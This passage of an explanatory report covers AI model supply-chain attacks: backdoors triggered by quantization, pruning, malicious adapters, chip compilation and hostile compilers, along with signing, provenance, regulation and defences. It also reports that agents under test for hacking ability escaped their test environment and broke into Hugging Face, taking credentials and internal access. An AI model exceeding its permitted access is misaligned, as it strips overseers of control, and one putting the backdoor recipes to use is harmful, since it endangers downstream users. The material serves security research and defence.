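Criminals also use Hugging Face to store and advertise malware unrelated to AI models. Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, describes a malicious software package whose operator kept malware and stolen data on the site. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) counts 3,501 pages on Hugging Face that promoted fake game cheats. A company whose developers need the site cannot simply block it.

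### The break-in at Hugging Face

An attacker who gained control of a hub could replace a trusted publisher's model without imitating its name. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They got in through a malicious dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The dataset exploited two flaws to run code on a machine that processed uploads, so, as with pickle files, software executed part of what looked like data.

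The agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which summarises the company's later technical account, they accessed an internal database, production clusters, a few source-code repositories and five customer datasets. They also obtained service credentials, including one stored object containing 136 keys, and gained write access to some systems.

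Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered public models, datasets or hosted apps, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to their test, and tampering with public models would not have helped them. An intruder who wanted to plant backdoors might have used the same access to try.

The finding about public models depends mainly on the company's own investigation. A customer could check a model independently by comparing its hash with one recorded before 11 July and stored outside the hub. The hash shown on the hub would be less reliable, since an intruder who can replace a model may be able to replace its hash too.

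### What a signature proves

A digital signature protects against this kind of replacement. The publisher signs the model's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder at the hub can calculate the hash of an altered file but cannot sign it without the private key. Gu and colleagues recommended in 2017 that hubs require signatures.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so the signature also covers configuration files, loading code and separate chat templates. Publishers can sign with their own keys or with Sigstore, a free service that links each signature to an existing account, such as an email address, and records it in a public log.

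Suppose a mapping company downloads the backdoored US sign network from the experiment above, retrains it on Swedish signs without knowing about the backdoor, and digitally signs the resulting files. A camera maker downloads the model and finds that the signature is valid. This shows that the mapping company released these files and that nobody has changed them since. If an intruder had swapped the weights at the hub, the check would have failed. But the backdoor was there before the company signed, so the network's accuracy still drops from 74.9 to 61.6 per cent when a sign carries the sticker. Mir2k could have signed its models too, and those signatures would also have been valid.

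A signature also stops applying when somebody converts the model. Quantization changes the weights, so the signature on a full-precision checkpoint does not match the 4-bit file made from it. Whoever converts the model has to sign the new file, and the customer then has to trust the converter too.

Few publishers sign their models. Nvidia began signing the models in its own catalogue in March 2025, and IBM signs its Granite models, but Hugging Face leaves signing optional. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer et al., 2024) found signatures on almost everything in Maven Central, a Java software site that requires them, but on very little in Hugging Face. The data predate OpenSSF's tool, so they do not measure how many publishers have adopted it, but they suggest that most publishers will not sign unless a hub makes them. Signatures also help only if customers check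 them, and nobody seems to have acted on the mismatched hash in the Caffe Model Zoo.

### Build records and bills of materials

A signature does not reveal how the publisher made the model. Provenance is a checkable record of where a model came from and what people did to it. The best-known framework for such records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which OpenSSF maintains and which was designed for ordinary software. It has three levels for the process that builds a file:

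- At level 1, the producer supplies a record of how it built the file and from what.
- At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record.
- At level 3, the service also isolates each build from others and keeps its signing key away from the code it is running.

For a quantized model, the record could state that a specific service took the checkpoint with hash A, ran a specific version of a conversion program, and produced the 4-bit file with hash B. The customer could then check that A is the checkpoint it meant to use and B is the file it received. This would expose a stranger who uploaded a "small version" of a famous model that was made from different weights.

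A record of training can similarly list the hashes of the data, code and starting weights. But it is only a statement by whoever runs the service, and a contractor that trains models on its own machines could sign a false one. The replays and cryptographic proofs described earlier address this problem but require much more computation. Even a truthful record does not make the inputs safe. In the example above, it would correctly list the backdoored US network as the starting point.

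A bill of materials lists the components of a product. The two main formats for software, CycloneDX and SPDX, added entries for AI models and datasets in 2023 and 2024. A supplier can list the base model, datasets and libraries it used. The list is most useful after somebody discovers a problem. If researchers announced a backdoor in the US sign network, the camera maker could search its bills of materials for every product built on that network, including those that used it through the mapping company. Without them, it would have to ask each supplier. The search works only if suppliers listed every component, which a customer cannot check from the weights.

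### Official guidance and legal duties

Government guidance recommends many of these measures but generally does not require them. The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is voluntary. Under it, developers should publish hashes of the model components they share, keep records of their data and models, and justify any use of components that are poorly documented or secured. The standards body ETSI has since turned the code into a European standard.

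In May 2025, American security agencies including CISA and the NSA published *AI Data Security* with partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. They recommended that organisations track the origin of their training data, use hashes to detect changes, and sign each trusted revision.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of these practices compulsory. It covers most products with software that companies sell in the EU, including phones and cameras, while cars and medical devices come under separate rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The other main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then:

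- take due care when they use other people's components, including open-source ones;
- prepare a machine-readable bill of materials that covers at least the software's direct dependencies;
- protect programs and settings against unauthorised changes;
- handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years.

Breaking the most important rules can cost a company up to 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

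The Act applies less clearly to a downloaded model. It defines software as computer code, which plainly includes a model's loading code but may not include a table of weights. A manufacturer could therefore argue that weights do not belong in the bill of materials, but it would still have to assess the security risks of the whole product, including a backdoored model. The Act does not specifically require signed models. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act calls for measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components.

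People who publish free, open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act's duties for manufacturers. A company that builds a hobbyist's model into a camera is responsible for the camera's security, but the hobbyist does not have to supply a signature, a build record or a list of components.

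## Models that turn malicious when they are compressed

Quantizing a checkpoint invalidates its signature and also makes earlier test results unreliable. An attacker who knows how quantization programs round can prepare weights that behave well at full precision and badly after rounding. A customer who tests the checkpoint and then compresses it, even with a program that hasn't been tampered with, unknowingly triggers the attack.

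### The arithmetic of rounding

The simplest kind of quantization replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size s:

quantized w = s × round(w/s)

The file stores each weight w as the whole number round(w/s), along with one step size s for each group of weights. The whole number can take 256 values at 8 bits but only 16 at 4 bits. The program usually makes s just large enough for the largest weight in the group to fit, so fewer bits mean a larger step.

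Quantization with step size s rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of s. If s = 0.1, all weights between 0.05 and 0.15 become 0.1. Suppose part of a network adds two weights and passes on a signal only if the sum exceeds 0.25. Two weights of 0.14 add up to 0.28, so the signal passes. After rounding, both weights are 0.1, the sum is 0.2 and the signal stops. Two weights of 0.11 also round to 0.1, but their sum is 0.22, so the signal stops even before rounding. Two models can therefore behave differently at full precision and still have identical quantized versions.

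Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) proved in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that, in real networks too, a full-precision model's output can change while its quantized version stays the same. This happens when the output depends on a weight and that weight moves within the range of values that round to the same quantized value.

Quantization usually does little damage to a benign model because the rounding errors mostly cancel. If a unit adds up 1,000 weights and each is off by 0.04 in a random direction, the total is typically off by about 1.3. If all the errors have the same sign, the total is off by 40. An attacker who controls the training can make the errors add up where they do the most harm.

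### Training a model to change when rounded

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, trained image classifiers with an objective in two parts. The full-precision model f had to give the correct label y both for an ordinary image x and for an image xₜ that contained a trigger. The quantized model f_Q had to give the attacker's label yₜ when the trigger was present. Slightly simplified, the loss is

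loss = [L(f(x), y) + α L(f(xₜ), y)] + β L(f_Q(xₜ), yₜ)

where L scores how wrong an output is, and α and β set the balance between the terms. To attack several precisions at once, the attacker adds a copy of the last term for each number of bits. The training simulates the rounding as it goes along, as Apple's did, but Apple wanted the rounded model to behave like the original.

The table gives results on the ten-category CIFAR-10 pictures, with a white square in the corner as the trigger.

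| Network | Attack success at 32 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Clean accuracy at 32 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% | 85.7% | 81.6% |
| ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% | 93.3% | 88.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |

A tenth of the pictures already belong to the attacker's category, so a success rate near 10 per cent means the backdoor is inactive. Only VGG16 showed signs of the backdoor at full precision. The backdoored networks' loss of clean accuracy at 4 bits would not have looked suspicious, because honest versions of the three networks lost more, scoring 71.0, 84.7 and 66.8 per cent.

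Hong and colleagues also made VGG16 misclassify one chosen picture after quantization. At 8 bits, this worked for all ten pictures they tried, and overall accuracy stayed at 85.6 per cent. No ordinary test set would reveal such an attack. A cruder version reduced ResNet18's accuracy from 93.2 per cent to 10.0, but a customer would notice that as soon as it measured the quantized model's accuracy.

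Fine-tuning every layer on clean data removed these attacks, but retraining only the last layer for a new task left them in place. A network that had inherited the cruder attack scored about 74 per cent on its new task at full precision and 20 to 24 per cent after quantization.

In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) attacked programs that developers actually used. Their main target was TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), Google's software for small devices, which was on more than 4 billion of them by 2020. They also attacked a test release of PyTorch Mobile. They first planted an ordinary backdoor, then retrained the full-precision model to ignore the trigger while keeping the backdoor in its rounded version. They used two steps because training for both goals at once gave unstable results.

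The attack worked with three network designs on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The trigger had no effect on any of the 32-bit models, but it worked almost every time once the standard software, Google's TFLite, had converted them to 8 bits. The TFLite team confirmed that adjusting the software would not solve the problem, because the problem comes from rounding a finished model and not from a mistake in TFLite.

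### From image classifiers to language models

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) describes a version of this method for language models. The attacker first fine-tunes a model to do something harmful. Next, the attacker calculates for each weight the interval from w_low to w_high in which it would round to the same number. The attacker then fine-tunes the model to behave well again, and after each training step returns any weight that has left its interval to the nearest edge:

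w ← clip(w − η g, w_low, w_high)

Here η is the step size and g is the gradient. The repaired model behaves well but rounds to the same file as the harmful one. In the earlier example, the harmful model could have had two weights of 0.11. The repair raises both to 0.14, which is still inside the interval from 0.05 to 0.15. The attacker does not change the largest weights because they determine s.

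One model attacked in this way wrote secure code 82.6 per cent of the time at full precision, but less than 3 per cent of the time after conversion with LLM.int8(), a popular 8-bit quantization method. Quantization itself is the trigger, so the user's input doesn't need to contain one. The attack is powerful because it affects everyone who uses the compressed model, but it is also easier to catch, because anyone who tests that model for insecure code will find it.

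The most popular quantization methods for GGUF files are harder to attack. They divide the weights into blocks of 16 or 32, try several step sizes and offsets for each block, and keep the combination with the smallest error. Changing one weight can therefore alter the rounding of others in its block, which makes exact intervals impractical to calculate.

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that approximate intervals are good enough. They let each weight move only between its original value and its rounded one, and froze the weights with the most influence on the step sizes, which left 75 to 82 per cent free to change. The table shows four separate attacks on 4-bit GGUF models, the first three using Llama 3.1-8B and the last using Llama 3.2-3B.

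| Behaviour | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no security flaw that a scanner could detect | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 10.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% |

At full precision, the attacked models wrote safer code and complied with fewer harmful requests than the originals, so a careful customer might have preferred them. The attacker doesn't have to distribute the harmful version, because volunteers routinely convert popular models to GGUF. Hugging Face hosts more than 70,000 models in the formats that Egashira and colleagues attacked. A volunteer could convert, sign and share an attacked model without knowing it was malicious.

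An attacker can also design a backdoor that works only when the model is quantized and the input contains a trigger. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes such backdoors in AI agents, language models that use software tools. The researchers put the trigger in text that a tool returned to a 9-billion-parameter model. When the model was quantized to NF4, a 4-bit format, the attack worked in all 30 trials with the trigger and in none without it. It never worked at 16 bits.

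In another test, two servers loaded the same weights from disk, but one quantized them while loading. Only that server produced the attack. A hash of the file could not have distinguished the safe server from the dangerous one.

### Attacking an unknown quantizer

The attacker rarely knows which quantization program the customer will choose. In the example above, the attack works with s = 0.1 because the two weights of 0.14 sum to less than the threshold after rounding. If another program uses s = 0.07, each weight stays at 0.14, the sum is still 0.28 and the attack fails. With s = 0.06, each weight rounds to 0.12, the sum is 0.24 and the attack works again, so a finer quantizer is not necessarily safer.

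Dardini and colleagues prepared an attack for an 8-bit quantizer and then tested it with three 4-bit ones. The attack made translation models swap friend and enemy when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. With NLLB-200, a Meta model, it reversed 84 per cent of the relevant terms at 8 bits and 46 per cent with NF4, one of the 4-bit quantizers, but only 5 per cent with the other two. With M2M100, another Meta model, the rate fell from 86 per cent at 8 bits to about 6 per cent with all three 4-bit quantizers. They also gave two general language models a political slant that appeared at 8 bits but disappeared or almost disappeared at 4 bits.

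The attacker can sometimes raise the success rate by leaving certain weights out of the repair stage. When the researchers did this, NLLB-200's success rate at NF4 rose to 72 per cent, but M2M100's reached only 7 per cent. All four models had roughly 1 billion parameters and the researchers ran each experiment once, so the exact differences are uncertain. The attack also noticeably lowered the translation models' quality at full precision, by 5 to 6 points on a 100-point scale.

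An attacker can do better by preparing one model for many quantizers, keeping each weight in a range that suits all of them. Egashira and colleagues did this for nine GGUF variants at once. Depending on the variant, between 11 and 44 per cent of the code generated by the quantized models was secure, compared with 100 per cent at full precision.

They also tried their method on two quantizers outside the GGUF family, HQQ and GPTQ. The share of a small model's code that was secure fell to 13 per cent with HQQ and 43 per cent with GPTQ, but the attempt to make the model mention McDonald's in its answers failed with both.

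### Malicious adapters on a trusted model

Customers who download the base model from a trustworthy publisher can still be at risk if they add a stranger's adapter. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, built adapters that behave normally on the full-precision base and maliciously on the quantized one. Let W be the weights of one layer of the base, A the adapter's contribution and x the layer's input. The layer computes

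(W + A)x at full precision

(Q(W) + A)x after quantization of the base

For an input x, quantizing a base layer's weights from W to Q(W) changes its output by (Q(W) − W)x. The base is public, so the attacker can quantize it and calculate Q(W) − W in advance. The attacker then trains the adapter on both versions of the base, so that the model gives wrong answers only when the base is quantized and the input is of one particular type.

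The researchers attacked a content filter, a classifier of financial news and a model that selects software functions. At full precision, the filter wrongly labelled 7.3 per cent of requests about a forbidden subject as safe, the same share as with an honest adapter. When the filter was compressed with each of five 4-bit quantizers, that share rose to between 48 and 94 per cent. The attack's success rate was 94 to 100 per cent on the news classifier and 88 to 98 per cent on the function selector.

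Li and colleagues trained each adapter against all five quantizers. Adapters trained against only one worked well with that quantizer and poorly with the others. Those trained on all five also worked with other settings, though one success rate dropped to 25 per cent. Their success rate was 40 to 78 per cent with three 4-bit quantizers not used in training, but only 12 to 16 per cent with an 8-bit one.

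Some developers merge the adapter into the base model before quantizing, which changes how the weights round. Merging reduced the attack's average success rate to between 43 and 63 per cent, so it isn't a reliable defence.

### Hostile quantization tools

All the attacks so far use an honest quantization program. If the program itself is hostile, it can add a backdoor to an honestly trained model. To see how, write the quantized weight as

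quantized w = s × (floor(w/s) + r)

where floor rounds down and r is 0 or 1. An honest program normally chooses the r that gives the nearer multiple. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, built an attack called QURA that chooses r to suit the attacker. It can round a weight of 0.14 to either 0.1 or 0.2.

Quantization programs often use calibration data, a few sample inputs, to help set the scales. The QURA attack creates a trigger and stamps it on copies of these inputs. It then estimates how much each weight matters to the backdoor and to normal accuracy. To strengthen the backdoor, it rounds some of the weights that matter most to it up or down as needed, and it rounds the rest to recover the lost accuracy. On the image classifier VGG-16, the trigger worked every time and accuracy fell by 0.8 per cent.

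The attacker only has to slip malicious code into the program and does not need to see the model or the data. This attack resembles the altered loss calculation described earlier, but it needs far less data and works after training. The full-precision checkpoint is clean, so examining it cannot reveal the attack.

A customer who still has the checkpoint can quantize it again with a copy of the program from another source. If both programs round to the nearest value with the same settings, the weights should match. The comparison is harder to interpret when the program chooses rounding directions to preserve accuracy, as some legitimate programs do, because the weights can then differ without tampering.

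### Pruning as a trigger

Pruning compresses a model by removing the weights that seem to matter least, often by setting them to zero. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes how an attacker can exploit pruning in the same way as quantization. Pruning programs score each weight's importance, and an attacker can estimate those scores during training. The attacker then puts the harmful behaviour into weights that will probably survive and the repair that hides it into weights that will probably be removed.

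Suppose a safety check works only if two weights add up to more than 0.25. With weights of 0.22 and 0.06, the sum is 0.28 and the check works. If pruning removes the smaller weight, only 0.22 remains and the check fails. The researchers tested their attack on five language models with three pruning algorithms and three kinds of harmful behaviour.

### Defences that change the weights

The simplest defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing. The repair stage may leave many weights near the edges of their intervals, where a small change can make them round differently. If noise raises a weight from 0.14 to 0.151, for example, it rounds to 0.2 instead of 0.1. Ma and colleagues recommended this defence, but Hong and colleagues found that a backdoor still worked about 99 per cent of the time after they added noise as large as the rounding errors.

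The right amount of noise also depends on the model. Egashira and colleagues needed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 for one model and 0.0001 for another, because 0.001 reduced the second model's quality. They found these values by testing for the attack, and a customer who doesn't know what to look for cannot run that test.

Another option is to change the rounding directions, as EFRAP does to undo the attack while preserving the network's intermediate results. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) tested EFRAP on image classifiers. In one 8-bit test, it cut the attack's success rate from 99.7 to 6.8 per cent without reducing accuracy. In a 4-bit test on MobileNetV2, it did much worse, leaving the attack's success rate at 38.6 per cent and reducing accuracy from 32.6 to 19.5 per cent. EFRAP is designed for image classifiers, not for models that generate text.

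Yang and colleagues proposed a method called QVec, which treats the change that quantization makes to the weights as a harmful lesson and subtracts some of it in advance:

W′ = W − α (Q(W) − W)

The customer then quantizes W′. With α = 0.3, a weight of 0.14 that would have rounded to 0.1 becomes 0.152 and rounds to 0.2, while a weight of 0.11 becomes 0.113 and still rounds to 0.1. The method therefore mainly changes the rounding of weights near the edges of their intervals. Editing a model's behaviour by adding and subtracting weight changes in this way is called task arithmetic.

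Google's Gemma-2B had been attacked so that it would mention McDonald's. At 8 bits, QVec reduced the rate of these mentions from 92.9 to 0.07 per cent, while the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 39.3 to 38.2 per cent. In the 4-bit format NF4, the defence worked equally well, but the MMLU score fell by 7 points. QVec was less effective against needless refusals, which it reduced from 60.7 to 10.3 per cent in another 4-bit format.

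The customer also has to choose α, preferably by measuring how much of the attack remains. QVec does not cover hostile quantization tools, programs that choose rounding directions adaptively, or ordinary backdoors that work at full precision.

Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, left the quantized weights alone and added a correction. They ran 50 harmless prompts through the quantized model, gave each layer's input to its full-precision version as well, and recorded the difference between the two outputs. They then found the directions in which these differences were largest. A small adapter restores the full-precision output in those directions:

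corrected output = f_Q(z) + (f(z) − f_Q(z)) P

Here z is the layer's input, f and f_Q are the layer's full-precision and quantized versions, and P keeps only the chosen directions. The researchers calculate the adapter directly, without training.

They compared this with other defences on four language models of up to 3 billion parameters, using three attacks and three harmful behaviours. The table gives each defence's worst result among these 36 combinations, averaged over three number formats. The last column covers a different attack, which inserts a few very large weights. If the largest weight in a 4-bit group is 0.7, the rounding step is 0.1. Adding a weight of 7 raises the step to 1, so a weight of 0.14 rounds to zero.

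| Defence | Highest attack success remaining | Change in MMLU score, in points | Success of the enormous-weight attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 68.2% |
| Random noise of 0.001 | 10.9% | −2.7 to +0.7 | 58.7% |
| QVec with α = 0.3 | 6.2% | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard, which optimises the rounding | 63.0% | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions per layer | 11.8% | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.9% |
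| ReQOR, all observed directions | 11.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3% |

QVec removed the most of the original attacks but also did the most damage to the model. ReQOR was the only one of these defences that worked against enormous weights. It also corrected ordinary rounding errors, which slightly improved the model's general knowledge. ReQOR needs about 3.2 per cent more memory with 32 directions per layer. Using all directions increased the average model size from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB, which loses much of the benefit of quantizing.

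Seo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to produce little difference on harmless prompts, which would leave ReQOR with nothing to correct. Their main tests covered only attacks in which quantization causes the harm without an input trigger. ReQOR restores the behaviour of the full-precision model, so it would also restore any ordinary backdoor in that model.

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked best against malicious adapters. They retrained the adapter on the quantized base with at most 256 trusted examples, which reduced average attack success to between 0 and 6 per cent and lowered task scores by no more than 1.5 points. Halving the adapter's strength was easier, but on financial news it left attack success at 30 per cent and lowered the task score by 22 points. Pruning the adapter barely helped.

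### Testing the quantized model

The most direct defence is to test the version that will run on the device. Dardini and colleagues point out that this would have revealed the harmful behaviour in every experiment they ran. It requires no change to the model, but the tests must cover the right kind of harm. A general measure of translation quality might not show that the model had swapped friend and enemy.

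Li and colleagues designed a systematic version of this test. The customer gives the same labelled examples to the full-precision and quantized models and groups them by correct answer. For each group, it calculates

H = examples that only the full-precision model answers correctly / all examples in the group

and rejects the model if H exceeds a chosen limit in any group. Looking at each group separately matters because an attack on one category may hardly affect overall accuracy. With 60 examples per group, the test caught the malicious adapters at least 99 per cent of the time for every task and quantizer. It wrongly rejected honest adapters at most 4 per cent of the time.

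The test takes little effort for one model, but its result applies only to the configuration tested. A developer who ships a 4-bit version for some phones and an 8-bit version for others has to test both, and test again after changing the quantization settings. Ma and colleagues expected customers to prefer inspecting the full-precision model once, a habit these attacks exploit.

The comparison also requires examples that set off the attack. Li and colleagues targeted whole categories of input, so ordinary labelled examples were enough. The agents in *AGENTQ* chose the wrong tool only when the trigger was present, so the customer would have to search for possible triggers as well as compare the model at each precision. That search is difficult even at full precision, where most backdoor detectors are designed to work.

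## Models that change when they are compiled for a chip

Even testing the quantized file does not cover the program that runs on the device, because a deep learning compiler first turns the file into code for a particular chip. Compiling slightly changes the model's arithmetic even when the compiler is trustworthy, and an attacker can build a model that misbehaves only after that change. An attacker who controls the compiler can add a backdoor to any model it compiles.

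### What a compiler does

The compiler first reads the model as a graph, in which each node is an operation, such as a multiplication, and each edge carries a result from one operation to the next. It then merges neighbouring operations so the chip does not have to store a result in memory and fetch it again. Finally, it writes code for one kind of chip and sets details such as how to divide a long sum among several processor cores.

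Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example of merging. A model computes (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1, and the compiler combines the two constants to get 0.1x + 0.2. The formulas are equal in algebra, but a computer rounds after every operation. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and x is 97.8, so that 0.1x is 9.78. Then

(9.78 + 0.3) − 0.1 = 10.1 − 0.1 = 10.0

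9.78 + (0.3 − 0.1) = 9.78 + 0.2 = 9.98

The results differ because the computer rounded 10.08 to 10.1 in the first line. In floating-point arithmetic, (a + b) + c can therefore differ from a + (b + c).

A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so real differences are much smaller. But networks add up very many numbers, and different compilers and chips group them differently. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) had two Nvidia data-centre GPUs each add up the squares of 10,000 copies of 0.01. The exact answer is 1, but the A100 gave 0.99999994 and the H100 gave 0.99999905.

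### Three kinds of equivalence

Let M(x) be the scores that the original model gives to the possible labels for an input x, and C(x) the scores from the compiled model. Chen and colleagues define three ways in which the two models can be the same:

- Semantic equivalence: the scores M(x) and C(x) are identical for every possible input.
- Decision equivalence: the same label has the highest score for every possible input, though the scores may differ.
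- Observable decision equivalence: the same label has the highest score for every input in a finite test set.

Researchers compiled three image classifiers with PyTorch's own compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, for a server processor and a workstation GPU, and ran 100 test images through each version. The scores always changed, by less than a millionth, but the labels never did. Nobody can directly test whether the labels match on every possible image, because there are far too many. Developers at most check a test set, which guarantees nothing about other inputs, such as images with a trigger.

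### Turning a rounding difference into a backdoor

In the attack that Chen and colleagues designed, the customer uses an official, unmodified compiler, and the attacker controls only the model. The attacker has to turn a difference of about a millionth into a different label. Networks contain units that stay at zero until their input h passes a threshold v:

output = max(0, h − v)

Suppose an image with the trigger gives h = 2.000001 in the original model and 2.000003 in the compiled one. If the threshold v is 2.000002, the output is zero before compilation and 0.000001 after. Later layers could multiply this by ten million to get 10, enough to outweigh the other signals in the network. Ordinary images give values of h well below v, so the output is zero in both versions.

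To arrange this, the attacker designs a trigger that produces unusually large values of h, measures how compilation changes them, and sets the threshold between the original and compiled values. The attacker then trains the later layers to give the correct label when the unit outputs zero and the attacker's label otherwise.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on six image classifiers, with the same three compilers and two processors. Before compilation, the trigger worked about as often as chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. The paper's summary gives a success rate of 100 per cent after compilation, but the detailed results range from 96.6 to 100 per cent, with 32 of the 36 combinations above 99.8 per cent. The table shows the results for PyTorch's compiler on the GPU.

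| Network and number of labels | Clean accuracy, honest model | Clean accuracy, attacked model | Trigger success before compilation | Trigger success after compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, 10 | 88.6% | 87.7% | 10.8% | 100% |
| VGG16, 10 | 93.0% | 90.1% | 10.0% | 100% |
| ResNet18, 100 | 77.6% | 76.1% | 1.3% | 100% |
| VGG19, 100 | 73.3% | 72.7% | 1.0% | 99.98% |
| ResNet34, 200 | 67.1% | 65.5% | 0.7% | 99.9% |
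| ResNeXt29, 200 | 65.7% | 63.6% | 0.9% | 96.7% |

The attack lowered clean accuracy by up to 3 points. Each attacked model gave at least 99.9 per cent of clean test images the same label before and after compilation.

An attacker who does not know which compiler the customer will use may still succeed. An attack on a VGG19 model prepared for ONNX Runtime on the server processor also worked with every other combination of compiler and processor, though attacks on other models transferred less well. The attacker can also target a single combination. The attack on one ConvNet model had a success rate of 99.8 per cent with PyTorch's compiler on the GPU but stayed at chance with the other five combinations, so a customer who tested the model only with those would not have detected the attack.

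The same idea works less reliably on language models that generate text. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a trigger in the prompt to attack seven such models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Before compilation, the models answered about 89 per cent of triggered prompts correctly. After compilation with PyTorch, they gave the attacker's answer to 85.1 per cent. When the researchers ran the same models in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, the figure fell to 55.3 per cent. Each task had only two possible answers, so the vLLM result is weak evidence that the backdoor transfers to that program.

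Changing the chip can be enough to change a model's output, even if the compiler stays the same. Möller and colleagues modified image classifiers so that one chosen image received different labels on different Nvidia GPUs. This worked at least 94 per cent of the time for almost every pair of GPUs they tried. A company investigating a suspicious image on its development machines would then see the correct label, while its production machines gave the wrong one. The attack needs no trigger, but it affects only the chosen images and became ineffective with more than four of them.

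### Near-ties in popular models

Chen and colleagues also looked for accidental changes in 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, including Microsoft's ResNet-50, which had more than 220 million downloads. For each model, they started from 100 photographs and adjusted the pixels until the scores for the two most likely labels were almost equal. They then compiled the model for a GPU with PyTorch's compiler and checked whether the label changed. They found images whose label changed for 31 of the models.

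A simple rule explains why they had to search for near-ties. If compilation changes no score by more than ε, the winning score can fall by at most ε and its closest rival can rise by at most ε. As Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, prove, the label therefore cannot change if

highest score − second-highest score > 2ε

When ε is one millionth, an input's label can change only if its top two scores are within two millionths of each other. Few ordinary photographs have scores that close, and none of the 100 test images in the earlier experiment changed labels.

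The survey therefore shows that compilers that no one has tampered with can change the decisions of widely used models, but only between two answers that the model already scored almost equally. It is not evidence that anyone had planted a backdoor in those models, or that an attacker could choose the label they give. Chen and colleagues call the inputs "natural triggers" because they could replace some of the pixels with random values and still change the label at least 80 per cent of the time. In one example, they replaced 25,373 pixels, about half of the 50,176 in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for these models. The rest of the picture had to stay as it was, which makes such a trigger far less useful to an attacker than a sticker that works on any stop sign.

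The rule also doesn't protect against the deliberate attack, in which the attacker makes ε large on triggered images. A customer can measure ε only on the inputs it has, and ε is tiny on those.

Compiler mistakes can do more damage than rounding. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that affected its Claude Haiku 3.5 model in August and September 2025. The compiler for Google's TPUs had raised the precision of some calculations that choose the next token but not others, so parts of the program got different results for which token was most probable, and the program sometimes dropped that token. When engineers corrected this and removed an earlier workaround, they exposed a second fault in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

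Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. The fault also appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. It was accidental, but a deliberate change that affected so few outputs would have been at least as hard to find.

### Hostile compilers

A hostile compiler can add a backdoor to an ordinary model. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified the TVM compiler to insert a trigger detector into every model it compiled, along with a switch that replaced the model's output when the detector found the trigger. The trigger worked every time, and accuracy on clean inputs did not change, because the compiler left the weights alone. The weights, the training data and the original architecture contain no sign of the backdoor.

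The compiler can also use triggers that a network would struggle to learn. One image trigger slightly changes the colours in a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, in a pattern of 300 yes-or-no choices. There are 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, so a customer could not find the right one by trial and error. The text trigger is a sequence of distances between repeated words, such as seven particular distances between one "and" and the next. The chosen sequence did not occur in Wikipedia, so it would be unlikely to appear in a test set.

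Clifford and colleagues describe three ways such a backdoor could reach a customer. The customer could download a model that somebody else has compiled, or install a compiler without checking its source code. The attacker could also hide the backdoor in code they contribute to a legitimate compiler project, perhaps code to support a new chip.

The backdoor is difficult to find in the finished program. In a compiled version of the language model BERT, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000, counted after a tool had translated the machine code back into readable form. If a developer compiles a clean model with this compiler and signs the result, the backdoored program will have a valid signature.

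### Format converters

Before compiling a model, developers often convert it from the format of the library that trained it, such as PyTorch, to one that the compiler can read. A common choice is ONNX, which many programs support. The converter replaces each operation with an equivalent in the new format, and a mistake can produce a file that loads normally but computes something different from the original model.

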